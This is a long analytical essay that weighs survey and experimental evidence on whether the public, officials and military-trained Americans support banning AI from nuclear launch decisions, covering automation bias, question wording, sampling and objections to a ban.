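Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of rounds. This finding is much less reliable. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and their total for the civilians is 1,592 rounds. But if 702 civilians played five easy rounds each and got AI advice in 45% of them, there were only about 1,580 rounds with any AI advice. The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. If so, the 45% rejection rate isn't good evidence that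 either group distrusted the AI.

#### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI probably helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The groups differed in many other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The cadets were also much better at the task, answering 77% correctly in practice, while the civilians' 52% was barely better than guessing between two answers. Civilians who couldn't tell the aircraft apart may have had good reason to take advice. In the statistical model, however, practice scores did not predict errors, so skill may not be the explanation.

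The three years between the surveys may matter more. Chatbots spread widely in that time, and many people have now seen AI make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding has not changed enough to spoil the comparison. That is hard to accept without a new public sample, which would have been the simplest way to check.

Even if training does explain it, the result applies only partly to nuclear command. The cadets resisted bad advice in rounds where they could check it by looking at the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, where a key feature was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice. A president who has to act on satellite data before radars detect anything faces a situation much more like those harder rounds. The study also measured only the mistake of following bad advice, not the mistake of doing nothing because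 the machine raised no alarm.

#### People who know a little about AI

The civilians came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only urban adults.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that those who learn more come to understand its limits. The advice was sometimes correct, so a higher rate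 is not always worse, but the pattern suggests that people's reliance on AI does not steadily rise or fall as their background in it grows.

The public has probably moved along that curve since 2022, though nobody knows how far. Only 25 of the study's roughly 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. In 2025, 33 of the 236 cadets did.

Liking AI is also different from deferring to it. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but less inclined to think it more accurate than humans. Among civilians, the share who agreed that it was more accurate was 27 points larger than the share who disagreed, while among cadets it was 7 points smaller. A poll that asked only whether people feel positive about AI would have shown the cadets as the more trusting group, and would have given the wrong idea of who was more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

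### Americans with military training

Neither experiment shows what people with military experience think about nuclear weapons themselves. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked about this in the summer of 2024, in a YouGov survey of 750 veterans and serving personnel and 750 members of the general public. Both groups answered the same questions.

Military-trained people and the public gave almost identical answers. According to UMass Amherst, 55% of the military-trained group and 56% of the public favored stricter conditions for a nuclear launch. The two groups were equally opposed to ever again allowing a nuclear strike on a populated civilian area. Their reasons differed more. Military-trained people were more likely to mention retaliation against Americans and damage to the norm against nuclear use, while the public worried more about mass starvation,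 fire and radiation.

This similarity is surprising because the two groups were so different. The military-trained sample was 90% male and the public sample 48%, according to the Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024). About 47% of the military-trained sample were 65 or older, compared with 21% of the public sample. Republicans outnumbered Democrats by 11 percentage points in the military-trained sample, while Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 9 points in the public sample.

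Party differences alone could have produced a gap between the military-trained sample and the public. In YouGov's poll on approval by Congress, Democrats were 38 points more likely than Republicans to want it for any nuclear use. The military-trained sample had 10 points more Republicans and 10 points fewer Democrats than the public. If members of each party held the same views as in YouGov's poll, the military-trained group would be about 4 points less favorable (0.10 × 38) even if service had no effect. That difference would be within the surveys' margins of error, so the near-equal results don't show whether military training offset it.

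#### Ten points in two weeks

The lab surveyed another 750 veterans and serving personnel from June 9 to 23, 2025, while Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. Support for leaving the nuclear decision to the president alone fell by 10 points over three phases of the survey, according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*. Overall, 32% wanted to keep the president's sole authority, 47% would permit nuclear use only in "limited and extreme circumstances", and 21% said nobody should ever use nuclear weapons.

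The fall may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline suggests. If the phases were equal in size, each had about 250 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two of them would be roughly 8 points. The survey's stated margin of 4.3 points is about a fifth larger than the simple formula gives for 750 people, presumably because of weighting, and the same adjustment brings the margin for the difference close to 10 points. The phases probably weren't equal in size, since American bombers struck only a day or so before the survey closed. People who answer an online survey on its first day may also differ from those who answer two weeks later.

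The three answers combine who decides with when a launch is acceptable. Someone who thinks the president alone should be able to order a launch, but only in retaliation, could reasonably choose "limited and extreme circumstances." The lab asked people who favored limits what kind they wanted, and 44% chose approval by another authority besides the president. If only the 47% answered that question, the people who chose this limit make up about 21% of the whole sample. The 32% figure therefore doesn't mean that 68% want to take the decision away from the president.

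When the same respondents imagined being ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city, 44% said they would comply, 42% said they would refuse, and 14% gave another answer, often that it would depend on whether the United States had been attacked first. None of the questions mentioned AI. But people's ability to refuse is one of the few checks on a launch order below the president, and a system that carried out orders automatically would remove it. A poll about a ban could ask military respondents whether they value that check, which most civilians have probably never thought about.

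### Age, sex, party and country

Without a direct poll on a ban, the closest evidence on differences by age, sex and party covers AI in national security generally.

Gallup found in 2025 that adults under 40, women, Democrats and people who don't use AI were more likely to expect AI to make national security risks worse. Those aged 65 and older, men, Republicans and AI users were more optimistic. The widest age gap was between people under 30 and those 65 or over. In the Rasmussen survey, a sizable minority of young voters would let AI control the largest militaries. Both results could be true if most young people are pessimistic and a minority are enthusiastic. Rasmussen did not ask older people, so its survey can't show whether they are more or less willing than the young to give AI that control.

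Differences between men and women depend on what researchers measure. Women in Gallup's survey were more pessimistic about AI than men, but in the nine-country aircraft task they were more likely to change their answers after advice, by about 3.5 points when it came from AI and 3.4 points when it came from a human. The difference in the task therefore seems to reflect how people respond to advice in general and to have little to do with trust in machines. Education similarly had small effects for both kinds of adviser, and age made almost no difference.

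In the same task, people further to the right politically were slightly more likely to change their answers after AI advice. With other factors held equal, the estimates imply a rate of roughly 22% at the far left (0 on a scale of 0 to 10) and 28% at the far right (10). That fits Gallup's finding that Republicans are more optimistic about AI, although left and right mean different things in Sweden, China and the United States.

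Americans differ much more by party when a question involves the current president. Among people who had heard of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, 57% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans told ITIF (2026) that penalizing the company was government overreach. In YouGov's fall 2025 poll of 1,148 adult citizens, most Democrats but only about a third of Republicans thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war.

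A question about AI in a nuclear launch could set respondents' feelings about AI against their feelings about the president. In 2026, "a human must decide" means in practice that Donald Trump decides. A Democrat who distrusts AI may hesitate to agree with that wording, and a Republican who is relaxed about AI may want the president to keep the decision. Both might answer differently under another president. Asking about "any future president" could reduce this problem, though respondents would probably still think of the current one.

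In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, respondents' country explained little of the variation in support for military AI, though a country's nuclear history could matter more to opinions on a ban on AI in nuclear decisions. In the *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* experiments, preferences about nuclear use depended heavily on context and personal differences, so a person's party or sex is a weak guide to what that person would want in a crisis.

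### Who agrees to take part, and who pays

Researchers recruited the expert groups in these studies in very different ways, which affects how far anyone can check the results. At West Point, the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of extra credit. About 45% took part. The list of cadets was complete, so Kahn and colleagues knew exactly whom they had missed. YouGov's 117 MPs also belong to a known group, so researchers can compare their party mix with that of the whole House, but they still can't tell whether MPs who answer surveys are unusually interested in defense.

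IST had no such list, and more than 93% of its 111 practitioners had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present this as a strength because such people will probably be the first to act on the risks. They are right if the aim is to learn what officials close to AI policy think, but it is a weakness if the aim is to learn what the national security community as a whole thinks. Only about eight respondents lacked that experience, which is too few to show whether people outside AI policy answer differently.

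The direction of the bias isn't obvious. The usual suspicion is that people who work on AI risk are more worried than their colleagues. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that people who know AI well may instead rely on it less because they understand its limits. In that case, the sample would be cautious for a good reason, and a larger sample of less experienced officials would trust AI too much.

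A funder can also influence which subject researchers choose, how they word a question and which result they put in the headline, without changing any respondent's answer. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), and a Future of Life Institute representative said in IST's press release that the work should be a "wake up call for policymakers." IST's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the survey report includes answers that don't help the campaign, such as those from respondents who were positive about AI in nuclear command.

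Other sponsors have interests too. Lex International, a Swiss nongovernmental organization that aims to "drive meaningful change", helped pay for both Massachusetts surveys. The US Air Force's research office and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon social science program, funded the British experiments. Schwartz and Horowitz found that automated nuclear threats can be useful to the country making them, but still argued that states should not adopt such systems. They preregistered their predictions, recording them publicly before collecting data, which gives readers some protection against selective reporting. IST has published no comparable record, though a descriptive survey has less need for one.

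### Expertise or a different question?

A gap between expert and public figures can't simply be attributed to expertise. On lethal force, the adults in ITIF's poll were 23 points more likely than IST's practitioners to insist on a human, which a commentator could misread as evidence that experience makes people more comfortable with autonomous weapons.

Some of that may be true, since defense officials may have wanted to leave room for ships' automatic missile defenses. But the practitioners probably ticked items on a list, while the public answered a question about one principle. The word "authorization" in IST's item could also cover an officer's approval hours before an attack, while "final decision" suggests approval of each strike. Judging by the wording effects in Morning Consult's poll, these differences between the questions could plausibly account for most of the gap.

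The reverse mistake, concluding that experts care more than the public, is possible with nuclear weapons. If a future poll found that 85% of the public wanted a human to decide on nuclear use, unsure respondents could account for the gap with the 96% of experts who want this. Unsure respondents are likely to be rarer among officials who have spent years on national security.

A fair comparison would ask several thousand members of the public about IST's seven red lines, in the same format and order, and weight the public sample to match the practitioners' age, sex, education and party. Any remaining gap would be a better estimate of how a career in national security affects people's answers. The estimate would still be imperfect, because people who choose that career probably differed from the rest of the public beforehand.

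## From survey support to an argument for a ban

Suppose a poll found that 80% of Americans wanted a person to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A campaigner might say that Congress should therefore ban AI from nuclear decisions. That conclusion follows only with the help of four premises:

1. The survey records opinions that people really hold.
2. Those opinions are about the ban that the campaigner proposes.
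3. The opinions would hold up against counterarguments and costs.
4. Opinions like these give a government a reason to legislate.

If all four premises are true, the government has a reason to pass the ban, although other reasons might still outweigh it. The premises are much better supported for a ban on AI making the launch decision than for a ban on AI advice or on all AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Even for the launch decision, nobody has properly tested whether support would survive a good counterargument.

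### Do people have opinions about nuclear AI?

Few people have thought about AI in nuclear command, so some may make up an answer when a pollster asks about it. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in 1964, using data on Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Converse concluded that some people held firm views on any given issue and that many of the rest chose almost at random, out of politeness to the interviewer. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

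Random answering alone could not have produced the larger majorities in polls on AI and killing. In the ITIF poll, 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 21% gave some other answer. People who answer at random pick each side about equally often, so at most about 21% of the sample said yes at random, and at least about 58% meant it.

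But made-up answers aren't necessarily random. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people are ambivalent because they hold conflicting considerations, meaning reasons to favor one side of an issue or the other. A question brings a few of these to mind, especially any that the questionnaire or the news has just raised, and people answer from those.

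Zaller and Feldman give an example from 1980, when interviewers asked the same Americans in January and June whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia. Only half gave the same kind of answer both times. Just 13% switched to the opposite side, though, and the share in favor of cooperation barely changed, from 41% to 43%. So the overall percentage can stay steady even when many people change their answers.

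The order of questions can also change how much support a poll finds. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked a second group whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73% of that group agreed to admit Russian ones. The earlier question had presumably made people think about fairness.

A question about nuclear AI could work the same way. In an Associated Press story about AI in the Los Angeles Times, a Minnesota truck driver brought up *Terminator*, in which a computer system starts a nuclear war. Someone with that film in mind will probably reject any role for AI, while someone who has just read about a reckless president might like the idea of software that could delay an order.

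The best reply is that people can hold a firm moral rule without technical knowledge. A person doesn't need to understand radar to think that no machine should decide to kill millions of people. In Converse's own data, people with a particular interest in an issue gave much more stable answers about it. *Belief Systems Today*, a review of the research that followed his paper, argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much study as non-attitudes.

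But even firm moral views can conflict. *Greater Goods*, a study of Americans' attitudes to nuclear use, found that retribution, deference to authority and loyalty to one's own group were all associated with support for using nuclear weapons, and that respondents weighed such concerns against each other. After a nuclear attack, a person who had always wanted a human to decide might care more about ensuring retaliation, even by a machine.

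No known poll has tested how firm the rule is by asking the same people about AI and nuclear launch twice, several months apart. The size and consistency of the majorities suggest that opposition to machines deciding on their own is real, at least as a starting point. Opinions on AI in warning or planning are much more likely to be made up on the spot. When the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues offered "cannot assess" as an answer, about one respondent in eight rated none of the military uses.

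### From a principle to a particular ban

Most of the evidence shows support for a norm, but a campaigner needs evidence of support for a ban. In IST's survey, 96% agreed that humans should decide on nuclear use, and in ITIF's, 79% said the same about lethal force in general. Neither group was asked about a law. The surveys that did mention prohibition were either tiny or about something else. Roughly 24 practitioners chose "red lines or prohibitions" for nuclear AI, and 74% of respondents in the 2025 Maryland survey supported a treaty on autonomous weapons that didn't mention nuclear weapons.

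A campaigner could try to complete the argument for a legal ban by adding that it would protect human control better than current policy does. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how governments behave, and the polls contain no evidence for it.

A ban can also fall short of what supporters of human control want. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes a hypothetical command chain with no people between the satellite data and a confident recommendation to the president, who then decides. This satisfies a promise to keep a human in the loop, but the president knows only what the AI has reported. Someone who supported human control because she wanted a person to weigh the evidence would think a ban on AI launch decisions was far too weak.

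The people who agree that "humans should decide" probably include some who would find a narrow ban unnecessary and others who would find it inadequate. Their agreement is real, but it is poor evidence for any particular bill.

### What would count as a fair test?

A fair test of support for the ban could start from the experiment in the model questionnaire, which compares people who read an argument on each side with people who read none. Someone who opposes the ban should write the argument against it, and the question should state the ban's drawbacks, such as a weaker guarantee of retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Ideally, the researchers would survey the same people again a few weeks later, since the effect of an argument can fade.

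No known survey has done this for AI in nuclear decisions. The Maryland surveys come closest, but they covered other weapons and had no group that voted without reading the arguments.

The closest experiment on a nuclear prohibition concerns a ban on the weapons themselves. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested how Americans' views of the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons changed after they read criticism of it or learned that other people opposed it. The US government's own objections, particularly on security and the treaty's effect on existing institutions, raised opposition to the treaty the most. None of the messages changed people's existing opposition to nuclear arms much.

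The finding seems solid, since Daarstad, Park and Balogh replicated the analysis and found no significant differences from the original results. In their response, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog and colleagues wrote that such messages can leave support for the treaty "significantly attenuated", even though most Americans want to eliminate nuclear weapons.

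The criticism reduced support for the treaty but left the underlying attitude mostly unchanged. A campaign against an AI ban might likewise leave people convinced that humans should decide while persuading many of them that a ban is a bad way to ensure it. The comparison has limits, partly because participants saw only hostile messages and not a balanced debate. The US government also rejected the weapons treaty outright, whereas it already accepts the principle of human control over launch. Officials would therefore have to attack an AI ban as unnecessary or unworkable, which might persuade fewer people than a warning about national security.

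### Does public opinion move officials?

Several experiments suggest that public opinion does affect leaders' decisions. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) presented a fictional crisis to current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel from Lebanon, and the government was considering an attack on their bases. One randomly chosen group read that more than 75% of voters supported the attack, and the other read that more than 75% opposed it.

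Members were more willing to attack when the public was in favor, and they expected a government that defied the public to suffer heavy political damage. According to the study's *Supplementary Information*, 87 of the 288 people contacted took part, and about three-quarters of them had already left the Knesset. Former members no longer face voters, so sitting politicians might be more responsive to public opinion than these results suggest.

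Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, ran a similar test on nuclear weapons with 103 British members of parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones. Participants imagined being the national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of people with missiles and nerve agents, and the president or prime minister was choosing between a nuclear and a conventional response. Some read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81% opposed it. In another scenario, India was considering how to respond to a Pakistani nuclear attack, and participants read a similar poll of Indian citizens. The table shows how the answers differed between low and high public support.

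| Share answering "likely" | US government employees | UK government employees | UK members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | 34% to 57% | 26% to 42% | 19% to 35% |
| Think their own leader would prefer one | 48% to 67% | 37% to 59% | 23% to 36% |
| Think India's leader would prefer one against Pakistan | 61% to 82% | 58% to 83% | 64% to 77% |

Among British members, the difference in advising a strike fell just short of statistical significance, and the difference in their estimates of what the prime minister would do fell well short. Public opinion mattered less when North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. The share who would advise nuclear retaliation rose by only 9 to 11 points, and the increase was statistically significant only among the British employees.

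Smetana and colleagues compare their results with earlier experiments on conventional force, which found gaps of 16 points in the Knesset, 19 among British members of parliament and 15 among American officers. The Knesset result would be weak by itself, because with about 43 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of up to roughly 20 points. Four studies with similar gaps are harder to dismiss. However, all of them used lopsided polls, and even with 81% of the public in favor, 43% of the American employees did not say they were likely to advise a strike.

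None of these experiments involved passing a law, but they make it plausible that a poll showing 80% support for a ban would influence some of the legislators who saw it. No such poll currently exists.

#### When should experts count for more?

The experiments show that public opinion can influence officials, but they don't show that it should. In the Iran scenario, public opinion made officials more willing to start a nuclear war. An advocate who says Congress should ban AI launch decisions because the public wants a ban has to explain why public opinion should count there but not in the Iran case.

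One answer is that citizens are entitled to set a standing rule about who may order a nuclear strike. The rule concerns who holds power over their lives and who answers for a mistake, and they have years to debate it. Choosing a weapon during a crisis, by contrast, depends on facts that most of the public doesn't have.

Expert judgment should count for more than public opinion on factual questions, particularly where experts find out when they are wrong. Engineers can measure how often a program misreads old radar data. Lawyers can predict whether a draft definition of AI would outlaw software that routes messages. The public has no comparable expertise on either question, so a survey majority for or against "AI in early warning" should carry little weight against good test results.

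Experts have much less of an advantage in deciding what risks are acceptable. If an automated system made deterrence slightly stronger and an accidental war slightly more likely, specialists could help estimate both effects, but no training teaches them how to weigh one against the other on behalf of everyone else. Their estimates would also be shaky, because nobody has observed how an automated deterrent performs in a war between nuclear powers.

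Experts and the public both seem to want a human to make the launch decision, so there is little need to choose between their views. That choice does arise for AI advice and AI warnings, but deferring to the experts wouldn't settle the matter because they disagree with each other.

### Objections to a popular ban

#### States already say that humans will decide

The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a ban might change nothing. Lin writes that "no serious proposal has emerged" to entrust a launch decision to a computer, and calls the idea of giving the launch codes to ChatGPT a caricature. Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 call for an American "dead hand" is close to a counterexample, but it was an article in an online magazine, not a government plan.

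The objection weakens the argument from surveys more than the case for a ban. If most people endorse what their government already does, their answers are a reason to keep that policy, but not obviously a reason to pass a law.

The usual reply is that a president can abandon a policy overnight, but repealing a law takes Congress. Guerra (2024), who lobbies Congress for the advocacy group Win Without War, adds a diplomatic reason in *Modernizing Arms Control*. When she wrote, Beijing was demanding concessions on Taiwan before it would discuss nuclear issues. Congress could pass a human-control law without waiting for China, and the law might build some confidence there. She calls such a law "essential but insufficient" and also wants AI safety research and joint missile notifications.

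These replies justify a modest law, but they weaken any claim that it is urgent, because a ban on something nobody plans to do mostly protects against a future change of mind. Such a law can be worth having if it is well drafted and imposes few burdens. A vague definition could make it burdensome by covering useful software.

#### Nobody could check compliance

Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but they can't show what a computer is doing. Lin argues that inspectors would have to look at the code actually running on a machine, and that a determined cheat could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable."

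This strong objection to a treaty has little force against a national law, because Congress can question commanders, cut off funding and order tests of American systems without any foreign inspector. Lin himself thinks countries are much better placed to manage the risks of their own AI through self-restraint.

Even for a treaty, the difficulty depends on how much a country would gain by cheating. A country that secretly used AI to find enemy submarines would gain a large advantage. A country with a secret automated launch system would gain much less, because the system can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it, and the country would bear the risk of an accident. Some governments might still want one. Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, and a regime that doubts its officers would obey a launch order might do the same.

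People who supported the treaty in the Maryland surveys may have assumed that its UN inspections would work, and nobody knows how many would have changed their minds after hearing Lin's argument about verification.

#### The bigger risks are elsewhere

The nuclear specialists in IST's survey worried most about flawed AI output and people trusting it too much. A ban on AI launch decisions would address neither. Lin likewise places most serious proposals between the launch decision and routine office software.

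His example is a false alarm from November 1979, when a training tape somehow got into an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce, so an AI that combined all the sensor readings would almost certainly have reported an attack. Avoiding the mistake required someone who could look beyond the data. A ban on AI in launch decisions would still have allowed that AI.

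Lin offers tests for judging each use of AI instead of a single prohibition. A use is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if companies are developing something similar, if people have time to review the output, if they can check it against known facts, if everything else can run without it, and if some safeguard would catch the worst failures. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out passes most of these tests. A warning classifier fails if people have only ten minutes to review its output, and they usually can't check that output against known facts either. An AI that decided to launch would fail almost all of the tests, so they support a ban on that use and graded rules for the others.

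Supporters of a ban can reply that Congress can do both. Gillibrand's bill, for example, combines prohibitions with an approval process for other AI in nuclear command. The worry is that legislators who have voted to "keep AI away from the nuclear button" may feel that they have dealt with the subject, and voters may agree. This is a reason to put the ban inside a broader law, not to oppose the ban.

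#### A unilateral ban could weaken deterrence

An enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing the president, and an automatic response would remove that hope. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments give this objection some support, since members of the British public found an automated nuclear threat more credible than one that depended on a leader's choice. Guerra notes that some experts have become less confident in America's ability to retaliate after a first strike, which could make a "dead hand" more attractive.

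In the experiment by Smetana and colleagues, officials judged India's threat more credible when the Indian public supported nuclear use, so adversaries may also pay attention to polls. A foreign government could mistake a popular campaign against automated launch for a general reluctance to retaliate. But people can want a human to make the decision and still want that human to retaliate, and most Americans want a retaliatory force strong enough to deter any attack.

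How much a ban would weaken deterrence depends on a country's forces. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo missiles would not need to launch on warning. The United States would give up very little as long as its submarines survive, but a state with a few missiles and minutes of warning could lose much more. British members of parliament didn't think that automation made a Russian launch any more likely, so it is also uncertain how much deterrence automation adds.

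No pollster has put this cost to the public, or asked whether support would depend on Russia and China accepting the same ban.

### How much do voters care?

A large majority can support a policy that hardly any of its members would base their vote on. Political scientists call the importance of an issue to voters its salience, and the 2026 polls show that AI as a whole has become fairly salient. In the October AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Respondents preferred to slow it down, and more thought the government should restrict AI than promote it.

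Neither survey shows that nuclear command is a priority. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many adults gave high importance to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important without choosing among them. No known poll ranks AI in nuclear decisions against jobs, prices or health care. The truck driver who mentioned *Terminator* said his main worry about AI was losing his job.

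Security policy can influence votes. Tomz and colleagues also asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between fictional parties or candidates, and security policy mattered about as much as economic or religious policy. In the Israeli version, though, "security policy" meant a party's general position between dovish and hawkish, which is far more visible than a clause about software in nuclear command. The Knesset members who feared defying the public had also read about heavy media coverage, demonstrations and letters to politicians, and AI in NC3 has prompted nothing similar.

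A law can pass even when the public gives the issue little attention. Neither party has much of an advantage on AI, and about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither to handle it, so members of both may find it easy to agree on a narrow ban that has no political downside for them. The Senate committee's launch clause advanced without any mass campaign. But the same lack of attention makes it easy for negotiators to drop the clause from the final defense bill, because most people who support the principle would never hear about it.
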